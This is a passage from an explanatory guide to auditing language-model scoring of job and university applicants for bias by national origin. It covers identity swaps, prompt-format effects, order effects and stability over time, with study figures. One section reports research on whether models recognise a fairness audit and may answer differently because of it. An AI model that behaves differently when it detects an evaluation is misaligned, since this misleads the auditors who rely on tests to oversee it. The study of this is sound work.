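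The danger is greatest when the model has learned from scores given by the same kind of graders who supply the reference scores. Gayed's model was trained on human-scored TOEFL essays and then compared with human grades from the same test. If both sets of raters tended to mark down East Asian writers, the model could have learned to do the same, and the comparison wouldn't reveal it.

### Controlling for too much

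The same problem arises when an auditor controls for other things that discrimination may have affected, such as past jobs, the prestige of a university or a previous employer's rating. Suppose domestic and foreign applicants are equally skilled, but employers have given internships to 60% of the domestic applicants and only 20% of the foreign ones. A model passes 70% of applicants who have had an internship and 20% of those who haven't, whatever their origin.

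The model passes 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50% of domestic applicants and 30% of foreign ones. This 20-point gap disappears when we compare applicants with the same internship history. The model reproduces the employers' discrimination against equally skilled foreign applicants, even though it doesn't respond to origin directly.

Controlling for internships can even hide a direct penalty. If employers demand more of foreign applicants, foreign interns will be more skilled on average than domestic interns. Equal scores for the two groups would then mean that the model was marking the foreign interns down.

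The auditor should therefore control for the quality that the score is meant to measure, and be wary of controlling for proxies. If internships taught skills that the job needs, controlling for those skills makes sense, but the auditor should still report the gap without that control. Even a perfect measure of skill doesn't show whether people had an equal chance to learn, and Johnson and McCaffrey write that if they didn't, it isn't enough for a test to work the same way for people of equal ability.

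Matching people on several characteristics does not by itself rule out biased scoring. GMAC, which runs the GMAT exam for business schools, matched test takers on multiple variables and found that automated essay scoring neither favoured nor disadvantaged any group it studied. That finding is reassuring only if unequal treatment had not already affected the matching variables.

### Getting better reference scores

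The most direct remedy is to have people regrade a sample without knowing where the writers come from. *Borrowed or kept?*, an experiment on how people reason with AI, used a procedure that would suit an origin audit. The researchers removed identifying information and shuffled the essays. Raters practised together on 10 to 15 essays until they agreed well enough, then at least two scored each essay. A third rater resolved any disagreement of two or more points on the seven-point scale.

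Removing names and countries doesn't hide non-native English. If the score is supposed to measure ideas, the auditor can have an editor correct the language of some essays without changing the content, then ask different graders to score the two versions. Any difference in scores measures how much the graders penalise the language. This wouldn't work for a test of English, because the editor would remove part of what the test measures.

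Using several independent graders reduces the effect of luck. Johnson and McCaffrey define the true score as the average over all possible raters. Their method needs at least two ratings of some responses to estimate how unreliable a single rating is. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) combined ratings from 12 raters into a "fair average".

Some graders are also stricter than others, which matters if a strict one reads most of the foreign applications. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates each grader's severity together with the ability of the people being graded and the difficulty of the tasks. But *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that such models usually assume a grader is equally severe with everyone. A grader who is strict only with foreign applicants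 breaks that assumption.

Adding graders doesn't remove a bias they all share. If each grader's random error has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, averaging 12 graders reduces it to about 0.17. But if they all take 0.3 points off for foreign phrasing, the average for that work is still 0.3 points too low. It helps to recruit graders with different first languages and check whether the gap between groups depends on who is grading. Lane (2023), in *Validity, Fairness, and Technology-based Assessment*, also recommends having raters think aloud as they grade, to check that they apply the scoring guide accurately to work from every relevant group.

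Auditors can also compare the scores with a later outcome. *Automated Coding of Communication Data Using ChatGPT* (2025) describes a standard set of checks that includes how well human and machine scores predict an external outcome for each group. A university could use first-year grades, though these may themselves be biased and exist only for the students it admitted.

If doubts about the graders remain, the auditor can calculate how much grader bias would change the estimated penalty. In the table at the start of this section, the model scored applicants from abroad 0.2 points lower than others with the same human score, and its score rose by 0.8 points for each point of human score. If the graders had scored applicants from abroad 0.3 points too low, the model's full penalty would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44 points. If they had scored them 0.25 points too high, there would be no penalty.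 An experiment with edited essays could show which case is closer to the truth.

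## Changing only the stated origin and scoring again

A comparison with human scores is reliable only if the graders are. An identity swap doesn't need human graders. It compares the model's own scores for two versions of an application that differ only in stated origin, so a consistent difference must come from the stated origin.

### From posted CVs to model calls

Social scientists have tested employers this way for decades by answering real job adverts with fictitious applications. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan did this in Boston and Chicago in an experiment published in 2004. Applicants with typically white names got about 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points (Gao, Jiang and Yan, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, 2026). A later experiment, with about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies, found a gap of 1.6 points.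 *Computer says 'no'* (Lippens, 2024) cites a worldwide average of 29% fewer positive responses for ethnic, racial and national minorities, ranging from 8% fewer for Hispanic candidates to 41% fewer for Arab candidates.

The method is easier to use on a model than on an employer. An employer who received the same CV under two names would notice, so field researchers have to vary the CVs, which adds noise. When a model receives each request separately, earlier requests don't affect later scores, so the auditor can send the same CV as often as necessary. Lippens ran 34,560 pairings of a vacancy and a CV through GPT-3.5 in about eight hours.

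### Building the matched versions

An auditor can start from real applications. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used applications from 801 people who wanted to teach in a Texas school district. They removed names, titles, pronouns and colleges, along with anything else that might contradict a new identity, such as a mention of a husband. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four ethnic groups and two genders. Each version got one of twenty names chosen for its group and one of three similar Texas universities, drawn at random.

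The auditor should also check that the model reads the new identity as intended. When Gaebler and colleagues asked their models for each applicant's race and gender, the answers in most cases matched the intended ones more than 90% of the time. Country names can also be misread. In the study by AlDahoul and colleagues, "Georgia" could mean the country or the American state. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned this ambiguity in 39% of its explanations for prompts involving Georgia, and Gemma, a small open model from Google, often seemed to treat the person as American.

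Each group needs several names, because a model may react to something other than a name's origin, such as its length or a famous namesake. In Lippens's study, one Central African male name averaged 62.6 out of 100 and another 69.7, while the groups' averages were all within 2.5 points of each other. Chance could explain much of the gap between the two names, because each name appeared on only about 43 CVs. The study used 812 full names, or about 45 for each combination of ethnicity and gender. With scores that vary as much as these did, the highest and lowest averages among 45 names that the model treated the same would typically be about 9 points apart.

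A paper by "an author from China" is better compared with one by an author from another country, or by "a person" of no stated nationality, than with an anonymous one. In the peer-review audit *Prestige over merit*, revealing an author's identity at all lowered the model's rate of rejection recommendations by 1.7 percentage points, so a comparison with an anonymous paper would mix the effect of having a named author with the effect of stating that the author is from China.

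### Order, repeats and pairs

If two people appear in the same prompt, the auditor should run it in both orders. AlDahoul and colleagues had models choose between a person from the Global North and one from the Global South, and found that listing the person from the Global South first multiplied that person's odds of being chosen by 4.5. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, chose the first person in 95% of prompts that began with the Global North and in 55% of those that began with the Global South, so testing only one order would have badly misjudged its preference. Brucks and Toubia found in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models* (2025) that telling the model the order is random doesn't solve this.

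Even if the model scores each version separately, the auditor should send the versions in random order. Otherwise, an unannounced model update halfway through could affect one group more than the other.

Comparing two versions of the same statement makes the test much more sensitive. Suppose an auditor has 100 statements, each in a domestic and a foreign version, and the foreign versions score 0.3 points lower on average. The statements differ widely in quality, so scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, but the difference within a pair has a standard deviation of only 1. The 95% interval for the penalty is then about 0.1 to 0.5 points. With 100 domestic and 100 foreign statements by different people, the interval would be about −0.5 to 1.1. Matching the precision of the paired test would take about 1,800 people in each group.

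Averaging scores from repeated calls reduces the effect of random variation in the model's answers, which can remain even at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise it. Suppose that in this example, repeated scores for the same version have a standard deviation of 0.6. Scoring each version five times instead of once reduces the standard error of the penalty from 0.10 to about 0.065. The auditor would need more statements to get it below 0.053, because the penalty itself varies from statement to statement and repeated calls don't reduce that variation.

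For yes-or-no decisions, only pairs with two different answers carry information about the gap. Gao and colleagues gave each model 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5 Turbo advanced only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The gap in callback rates is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. McNemar's test compares the two counts, b and c:

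χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 = 186

If names made no difference, this statistic would exceed 3.84 only one time in twenty. The result held when the researchers resampled whole job adverts to allow for similar answers among the four pairs from each advert.

### Names on CVs

GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, was the only one of fourteen models in that study to favour white names. Nine of the thirteen later models significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, and the other four had no significant gap. Among OpenAI's models, the gap went from 2.1 points in favour of white names with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.6 points in favour of Black names with GPT-4o-mini, and then to no detectable gap with GPT-5.4-mini in 2026. Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal came from changes in how developers train models after the initial learning from text. They consider a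 preference in either direction unfair.

Gaebler and colleagues also found that, across eight models, synthetic Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants generally scored moderately higher than white ones, and women higher than men. The pattern held when they reworded the prompt, left out the interviews or moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia. A later version of the study covered eleven models and again found modest differences in favour of women and minorities, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*.

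Lippens found a difference in the opposite direction. With vacancies and CVs in Dutch, GPT-3.5 gave candidates with Dutch names an average of 67.6 out of 100 and everyone else 65.9. Eastern European names scored lowest, 2.4 points below Dutch ones. Even white American names scored about a point below Dutch ones, which Lippens attributes at least partly to the language of the prompt.

GPT-3.5 favoured white names in one study, Dutch names in another and minority applicants in the Texas study. The studies may have used different versions of the model, and they also gave it different tasks. Gao and colleagues asked for a single "yes" or "no" on a short profile, while the Texas study asked for a written summary and several ratings of a full application. These conflicting results also weaken the case that bias simply reversed between model generations, because GPT-3.5 is the only early model supporting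 it. An employer can't assume that a published result applies to a different prompt, and results on American ethnic groups are weak evidence about bias by nationality.

### When the prompt states a nationality

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, stated nationality outright. They had each of four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral) write 50 short statements on each of 24 contested topics, such as vaccination and Taiwan's sovereignty. Each model then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements, from 0% to 100%, under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 assessments. One condition gave no source. The others credited the statement to a person, to someone from China, France or the United States, or to an AI model.

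When no source was given, average agreement was above 90% for every pair of models. Attributing the same statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement for all four models. It fell most for DeepSeek's model, which is itself Chinese, by 6.2 percentage points overall and 24 points on international politics. On geopolitical topics, agreement fell by 14 points for Grok 2 but only 2.6 for o3-mini.

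Germani and Spitale infer that the models judge a statement partly by whether it matches the view they expect from someone of the author's stated nationality. The models' explanations suggest that hostility to Chinese people isn't the main reason for the lower scores. DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% when it came from "a person" to 0% when it came from "a person from China", with the explanation that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favour of universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the author was "a person from the USA", with the explanation that the proposal didn't fit the American system.

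This fits the variation between topics. Chinese authors received no visible penalty on the environment. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek Reasoner agreed slightly more with Chinese authors and slightly less with American ones. An average over all topics hides the very large effects and the reversals.

These figures measure agreement rather than quality, so they don't show how many marks a Chinese applicant would lose on an essay. They give an auditor a reason to include essays with opinions that a model might treat as unexpected from someone of a given nationality, because an audit that used only essays about laboratory work could miss the effect. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, which announced the study's publication, recommends running the same evaluation with and without the source, which is a simple identity swap.

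### Separating country from institution

Changing the university in a candidate's file from MIT to the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador changes both the country and the prestige of the institution. If the score falls, the auditor can't tell which change mattered. In *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026) ran three experiments to separate such effects, each with 1,440 calls to four models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. The models scored candidates for scholarships, jobs, loans, research grants and policy funding from 0 to 10.

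The first experiment crossed three names with four universities. Juan Carlos Rodriguez and Omar Al-Hassan scored slightly higher than John Smith, by less than 0.1 points, and chance could explain the difference. With only one name per origin, this is weak evidence about names in general. Candidates from MIT scored 0.30 points higher than those from Guayaquil on a ten-point scale. That gap could matter near a cut-off, because scores for the same kind of candidate had a standard deviation of only about 0.4 to 0.9 points.

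In the second experiment, the researchers used a prestigious and a less prestigious university in both the United States and Latin America:

| | United States | Latin America |
|---|---|---|
| More prestigious | MIT: 7.758 | National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM): 7.525 |
| Less prestigious | Framingham State: 7.467 | Guayaquil: 7.447 |

The effect of prestige is the average difference between the rows, [(7.758 + 7.525) − (7.467 + 7.447)] / 2 = 0.185. The effect of country is the average difference between the columns, [(7.758 + 7.467) − (7.525 + 7.447)] / 2 = 0.126. Both were statistically significant. Together they add up to the 0.311-point gap between MIT and Guayaquil. An auditor who tested only those two might have attributed the gap entirely to country.

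Even this design may not fully separate the effect of country from that of prestige. The gap between countries was 0.233 points for the prestigious universities but only 0.020 for the others. MIT ranks well above UNAM, so part of the apparent country effect could be prestige. An auditor could settle this by using several universities of similar rank in each country, which would also keep the result from depending on one unusual university.

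The third experiment changed the journal in which the candidate had published. The candidate scored 1.94 points higher with *Nature* than with a little-known open-access journal that Leyva-Vázquez edits, a far larger difference than the 0.34 points between MIT and Guayaquil. Publishing in *Nature* is some evidence of good work, so this difference isn't necessarily unfair. But if researchers in some countries have less chance of publishing there, a model that relies on the journal could still disadvantage them.

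*Prestige over merit* kept the country fixed. GPT-4o-mini reviewed ten published scientific papers under 40 invented names and four American universities, with 50 repeats of each combination. The universities were Harvard, Stanford and a much less prestigious one in the same state as each. Including 500 anonymous reviews, there were 80,500 reviews, and asking five separate questions for each gave 402,500 responses. The researchers reworded the titles and abstracts because the model had recognised who really wrote six of the ten papers, and this could have overridden the invented names.

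Papers from the less prestigious universities scored about 1% lower when the model acted as editor and 0.6% lower when it acted as reviewer. As reviewer, it also recommended rejection more often (7.2% of the time rather than 6.7%). The average effects of race and gender were at most 0.3% of the quality score, although women's papers fared worse relative to men's at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford. The results are less general than the number of responses makes them look, because all the responses come from one model and ten papers. The audit included no authors at foreign universities, so it also can't show how the model treats them.

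### Separating region from national income

Region and wealth are also hard to tell apart. AlDahoul and colleagues paired each of 80 countries in the Global South with each of 32 in the Global North, in both orders, for three resources and four levels of academic seniority, which came to 307,200 prompts across five models. Averaged over both orders, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the person from the Global South 87% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 80% and GPT-4o 75%, compared with 30% for Llama and 15% for Gemma.

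The researchers then compared these choices with each country's GDP per person. For the three large models, a tenfold increase in the Global South country's income cut the odds of choosing its applicant to about a tenth. Between countries of equal income, Claude would choose the Global South applicant an estimated 48% of the time, Gemini 60% and GPT-4o 35%. A test that paired only Ethiopia with Germany would have shown a strong preference for the Global South, but not that it mostly followed income. For Llama and Gemma, the estimate at equal income was only 11% to 13%, so their preference for the Global North didn't depend on wealth.

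These preferences appeared when the models had to choose between two people. In a pilot where the five models judged requests one at a time, they approved every one. Claude declined to choose in 3.3% of the main prompts, usually on the grounds that choosing by nationality is discriminatory. An auditor should report such refusals, because dropping them could distort the result if they are more common for some countries.

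### What a swap can't reach

A swap tests only the clue the auditor changes. Gaebler and colleagues illustrate this with a model that deletes every name and pronoun before it scores an application. The model would pass any name-swap test but could still give people lower scores for other signs of their background.

The interview study by Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Filters*, shows how far the two results can diverge. They recorded practice job interviews with 100 people in India and 100 in the UK and Ireland, converted the speech to text and replaced names, cities and organisations with placeholders. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored the 194 usable transcripts. These are GPT-4o's median scores, from 1 to 5, as Rao and colleagues report them:

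| Trait | India | UK and Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| Hireability | 2.75 | 3.25 |
| Positive impression | 2.50 | 3.33 |
| Self-promotion | 2.50 | 2.75 |
| Storytelling | 2.00 | 3.00 |

Gemini's scores differed in the same direction, though its gap for self-promotion wasn't significant. UK transcripts still scored 0.44 points higher on hireability and 0.83 points higher on storytelling after the researchers controlled for sentence length, readability, variety of vocabulary and the use of hedging or assertive words.

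Rao and colleagues then took 50 of the Indian transcripts and gave each one eight different names, which varied by gender, caste and region (northern or southern India). Caste and region had no significant effect on GPT-4o's scores. Gender had small effects on two traits, but these disappeared in follow-up comparisons. An auditor who had run only this test would have missed that the anonymous Indian transcripts scored half a point lower on hireability.

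The study can't establish that the model is biased against Indian ways of speaking. All the swapped names were Indian, so it didn't test whether a British name would have raised the score. The two groups also differed in more than culture. The Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23 at one university, while half of the UK group were 30 or older and all spoke English as their first language. Some of the UK group may have given better interviews. The speech-to-text software may also have made more mistakes with Indian accents, and there were no human scores to compare with the model's.

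A better test would put British names on Indian transcripts and Indian names on British ones. Swapping in both directions matters because a foreign name may affect the score of fluent native English differently from that of a typical foreign applicant's English. The auditor can also vary the style by having the model, like the human graders earlier, score answers before and after an editor corrects the English.

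Suppose a model takes one point off for a foreign name and two for foreign phrasing. Swapping only the name would reveal a one-point penalty, but a typical foreign applicant would lose three points. Scoring all four combinations of name and phrasing would show both penalties and whether the name matters more when the phrasing also sounds foreign.

### The same content in different languages

Translation lets an audit change the language of the whole text. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) used questions and answers professionally translated into 22 languages besides English. Four LLMs scored the answers from 1 to 5, and four reward models, which are trained specifically to rate answers, scored them on their own scales.

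The LLMs' average scores differed by about 0.4 to 0.5 points between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages, although the content was the same. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic usually scored near the top, while English, French, Italian and Spanish scored near the bottom. With the same cut-off for every language, the reward models' acceptance rates differed by up to 43 percentage points. Two other LLMs, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern.

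Scores tended to be higher in languages with less text on the web. Zhou and colleagues suspected that models give higher scores in languages where they are less certain what counts as good writing. Scores rose with the model's uncertainty, but they still differed by language after the researchers controlled for uncertainty. The LLMs also received their scoring instructions in the language of the answer, which might have contributed to the gap. The instructions can't fully explain it, because the reward models had no such instructions and showed a similar pattern.

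The answers came from chatbot tests, not applications, so the gap could be larger or smaller for a personal statement. But a university that accepts statements in both Hindi and English should test translated pairs before applying one pass mark to both, because the same model could favour an Indian applicant who writes in Hindi and mark down one who writes in English.

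## How the format of the test changes the verdict

An identity swap measures the effect of origin only for the prompt and question format used. The same model can appear to favour a group when it scores people one at a time and to penalise that group when it compares them. Differences in format may explain some of the disagreement between published audits, including the conflicting results for GPT-3.5.

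### Rating people singly or ranking them side by side

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tests this with 600 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education costs, written under names typical of white, Black, Hispanic or Asian Americans. Fourteen models rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, ranked several by priority, and divided $10,000 among several people.

When the models rated requests one at a time, they favoured Black claimants over white ones by 0.09 points, Hispanic claimants by 0.06 and Asian claimants by 0.05. When they ranked requests side by side, they put Asian claimants 0.067 positions behind white ones. Hispanic claimants were 0.044 positions behind, which chance could explain, and Black claimants were level with white ones. An auditor would therefore report a bias in favour of Asian claimants from the ratings alone, but a bias against them from the rankings alone.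 Both effects are tiny, since a gap of 0.067 positions equals dropping one place in one of every fifteen rankings.

When requests differed only in the name, the typical model divided the money equally every time. When they also described different situations, which made the test less obvious, it divided the money equally in only 2% of the sets that varied race, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Some of that increase may be due to chance, because Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of direction, so random differences add to the average instead of cancelling out.

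### The same test in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, checked whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, using 12 profiles from each field and the 40 names from Lukk's study. Their main test, which they chose before collecting data, was whether the gap between Black and white job applicants reverses between rating and ranking. It didn't, and none of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing.

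| Comparison | Lukk, charitable aid | Vohra and Ravikiran | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, Black and white | Black claimants 0.09 points higher | 0.047 higher in hiring, 0.045 in lending, 0.003 in triage | Same direction, about half the size or less |
| Ranking in hiring, Black and white | No difference | 0.008 positions apart | A gap above 0.052 positions is unlikely |
| Ranking in lending and triage | Not tested | Could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.13 and 0.23 positions | Inconclusive |
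| Lukk's own requests, ranking, Asian and white | Asian claimants 0.067 positions behind | 0.064 behind, but the interval includes zero | Same direction, inconclusive |

The main test alone was largely inconclusive, because its interval was wide enough to include a reversal of the size Lukk found. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore added 600 sets of four job applications, which gave the tighter limit of 0.052 positions. But that limit applies to Black applicants, and Lukk's clearest ranking penalty was for Asian claimants. For Asian job applicants, the interval for the difference between rating and ranking ran from −0.29 to 0.24 standard deviations, so a small reversal remains possible. Vohra and Ravikiran also allowed tied ranks, so they didn't test the forced ordering used in earlier audits.

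The Singapore study by Tan and colleagues also suggests that changing the format needn't reverse the result. Models favored résumés with Chinese and Caucasian markers both when comparing résumés head-to-head and when scoring each one separately. Only the group in last place changed, from Indian candidates in the comparisons to Malay women in the separate scores.

### Candidate order and forced choices

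In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, being listed first improved rank by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect was 0.049, although the difference could be due to chance. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, also found that order significantly affected which of two résumés a model chose, while names had little or no effect. Order can matter much more when the model has to pick a winner. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models compared pairs of summaries, and swapping the order reversed 24% to 53% of their verdicts.

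Forcing a choice can also create an apparent bias. When Chen and Xiao made nine models choose between résumés of equal merit, the models selected minority versions at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo versions, far below the four-fifths threshold. The models mostly picked whichever résumé came first. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time, and the disparity disappeared. Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 ratio spurious, but an employer whose system forces such choices can't dismiss it, because applicants would lose places whatever the cause.

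### When a model recognises the audit

Lukk suggests that models may divide money equally because they recognise a test for bias. Vohra and Ravikiran investigated this by showing each model the request it had received earlier, in a new session, and asking what the request was for. When the applications were identical except for names signalling race, the models picked "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from a list every time. When asked to answer in their own words, they described it that way 89% of the time.

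The models had also given those identical applications equal ranks every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and they labelled those requests bias tests just as often. Equal ranks may therefore be the sensible answer for applications with the same content, rather than an effort to hide a racial preference. The experiment can't separate this explanation from recognition of the test, because identical content and recognition always occurred together.

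When the applications in a set also differed in quality, the models' answers depended on how the researchers asked about the set's purpose. Models choosing from a list of possible purposes called 70% of these sets bias tests, but they also chose that answer for 74% of similar sets with no demographic contrast. When asked to state the purpose in their own words, they identified only 2% of the disguised tests. An auditor should therefore ask an open question, since a list that includes "bias test" may lead models to choose it.

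### Different wordings of the same question

In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) collected 641,600 responses from eight models to prompts about 200 stereotypes. In a separate experiment, they asked each model whether it agreed with each stereotype, using five equivalent wordings such as "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Is this a statement you agree with?" The answer changed at least once for 17.1% of the 1,600 combinations of model and stereotype.

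On a matched subset, answers changed in 10.5% of cases across three different wordings and in 6.3% of cases across three identical calls. Rewording therefore added about four percentage points, and more than half of the instability would have occurred without it.

The researchers also compared ways of allocating 200 responses per model among prompts. They wanted to estimate a model's average rate of choosing the stereotyped answer across 360 prompts, which varied in wording, task, assigned role, viewpoint and tone. When all 200 responses came from one prompt, the estimate was off by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Spreading the responses at random across the prompts reduced the error to 1.9 points, and dividing them evenly among 18 types of prompt reduced it to 1.8.

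Broad coverage was bound to help here because the target was an average over all the prompts. A university that uses a single prompt needs to know how the model behaves with that prompt, and an average over 360 others could hide a problem with it. The statements also tested agreement with stereotypes, so the figures don't show how much rewording would change applicants' scores.

Covering several test formats matters more to a buyer choosing between models. Gan and colleagues found that 9 of 28 pairs of models swapped order at least once across four styles of task. In *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025), three tests of nationality bias ranked the small model Llama 3.1 8B last, second and third out of five. The researchers suggest that its caution put it last on the question-answering test. For example, it replied "Not answerable" when asked whether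 a British or an Iranian friend was a rude guest, although the text described the British friend as rude.

### Adding a harmless control

A model that changes its answer when the stated origin changes may be equally sensitive to any other edit. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, gave 919 medical questions to DeepSeek-R1. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers, but rewording one sentence changed 14.1%. A control edit should alter about as much text as the origin edit, because larger edits can change more answers. When the researchers increased the reworded share of a prompt from 5% to 60%, the share of changed answers to one question rose from 6% to 14%.

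Counting changed answers doesn't reveal whether one group loses out. Suppose an auditor makes two edits to 1,000 applications:

| Edit | Pass to fail | Fail to pass | Total changed | Net loss of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic origin changed to foreign | 90 | 60 | 150 | 30 |
| One hobby changed to another | 71 | 69 | 140 | 2 |

The two edits cause a similar number of changes, but the origin edit lowers the pass rate by three percentage points, while the hobby edit has almost no net effect. McNemar's test gives 5.6 for the origin edit, above the usual threshold of 3.84. The auditor should compare both the number of changes and their direction.

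Sometimes a demographic word has a clearly larger effect than a control word. In *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026), inserting "Black" into otherwise identical inputs raised five models' average F1 on a selection task by 0.102, while inserting "standing" in the same place lowered it by 0.008.

A hobby is a useful control only if it is irrelevant to the job and doesn't suggest an origin. A robotics club could be a real advantage for an engineering job, and some interests in the résumés used by Chen and Xiao did suggest an origin. Using several pairs of hobbies makes the control depend less on one unlucky choice.

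### Testing the deployed system first

The auditor should start with the exact prompt, scoring guide, model settings and type of answer that the organisation uses, because results for another type of answer may not carry over. Keita and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's salary estimates averaged $899 higher for male versions of a résumé than for female ones, but the models' job recommendations tilted only slightly towards management for men. If the system gives only a pass or fail, the auditor can also ask for a numerical score, which Roy and colleagues found generally better at distinguishing levels of qualification. The pass rate should still decide the verdict, because passing or failing determines what happens to applicants.

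Next, the auditor varies the wording. If the system compares people, the auditor also puts each origin in every position equally often. Suppose a university takes 100 statements and makes three versions of each: domestic, foreign, and domestic with a different hobby. Scoring them with the deployed prompt and three rewordings takes 1,200 calls, about as many as Purdue made for $25. The results could look like this, in points:

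| Prompt | Foreign minus domestic, with 95% interval | Second hobby minus first |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed | −0.30 (−0.50 to −0.10) | 0.02 |
| Rewording 1 | −0.22 (−0.42 to −0.02) | −0.03 |
| Rewording 2 | −0.35 (−0.55 to −0.15) | 0.05 |
| Rewording 3 | −0.05 (−0.25 to 0.15) | 0.01 |

The deployed system takes about 0.3 points off for foreign origin, and no rewording favours foreign applicants. The auditor should report all four results, because the average of −0.23 doesn't show how much they vary. It is too early to conclude that the third rewording removes the penalty. Its result differs from the deployed prompt's by 0.25 points, but if the two estimates are independent, the interval for that difference runs from about −0.03 to 0.53, which includes zero.

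Every group must also have the same applications in every format. Vohra and Ravikiran initially found that one rewording seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 relative to white applicants'. But in that part of the study, the applications with Black names were weaker, averaging 2.96 with the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those with white names. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01.

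An auditor can check whether the audit could detect a gap by planting one of known size in a copy of the results. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with their triage rankings and reliably recovered the larger planted gaps, but not ones as small as those in dispute.

### Can the auditor choose the verdict?

An auditor who tests many formats can pick among the verdicts, just as one who tries many groupings or score bands can. For such choices, *Fairness Hacking* (2023) recommends defining the hypothesis and the groups before analysing the data.

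For formats too, the auditor's dated plan should list every wording, order and control, and specify which result decides the verdict. Vohra and Ravikiran, for instance, kept their 36 planned comparisons separate from later ones and disclosed that they had added the extra hiring rankings after seeing the first results.

*One Model Many Scores* (2023) recommends a multiverse analysis, which runs every combination of reasonable choices and reports the whole distribution of results. An auditor then can't hide an awkward result, but can still fill the list with formats that are unlikely to reveal a gap. If nine unused prompts show no penalty and the deployed one deducts 0.3 points, the average penalty is 0.03. The verdict should therefore rest on the deployed format, with the others used to show how much the result depends on the prompt. An organisation that later switches from scoring applicants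 to ranking them needs a new audit, even if it keeps the same model.

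## Checking that scores and gaps hold over time

An audit describes a scoring system on the days when the auditor tested it. The provider may replace the model a month later, someone may edit the prompt, and next year's applicants may write differently from this year's. Temporal stability means that scores, and the gaps between groups, stay the same when someone measures them again. An auditor can check it in three ways, which pick up different causes:

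| Check | What stays fixed | What can cause a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Score the same item again with the same version | The work, the prompt and the named version | Random variation in the model's answers; unannounced changes in how the provider runs it |
| Score the same items with a new version | The work and the prompt | The new version, once the auditor has allowed for random variation |
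| Score new applicants in each period | The prompt, and the version if nobody changes it | Any of the causes above; different applicants; chance |

Only the check on new applicants shows how the system is scoring current applicants. It can't explain a change by itself, so the auditor also needs the other two checks.

### The same item, scored again

Talenteria, one of the recruitment platforms that Privacy International tested in January and February 2026, scored the same CV inconsistently. Its scores for a legal CV ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10 across ten identical listings, falling on both sides of the cut-off of 6 that the investigators set in a later round. Its scores for a technologist's CV ranged from 1.9 to 3.3.

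Talenteria also offers video interviews with an AI interviewer. According to Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026), the candidates read the same scripted answers each time and gave one stock reply to any new follow-up question. The legal candidate's scores still ranged from 4.9 to 6.0.

Talenteria (2026) replied to Privacy International that its AI features support recruiters and don't replace them. It added that the product had since moved from a GPT-4-generation model to GPT-5, with new scoring logic, so some of the results might no longer apply. That may be true, but a finding of no bias in the old version might no longer apply either.

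*Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision*, posted in July 2026, had nine models rate ten answers to common interview questions, from "No Hire" to "Strong Hire", in 27 runs on different dates. The temperature was 0, or as low as the model allowed. Using several dates let the researchers calculate agreement both within a run and across runs. Comparing the two can help separate ordinary randomness from a change between dates. The study measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if repeated ratings of an answer always agree and close to 0 if they differ as much as ratings of different answers do. It ranged from 0.16 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.85 for GPT-5.4-pro. The least consistent models gave the same rating in every repeat only 10% to 20% of the time.

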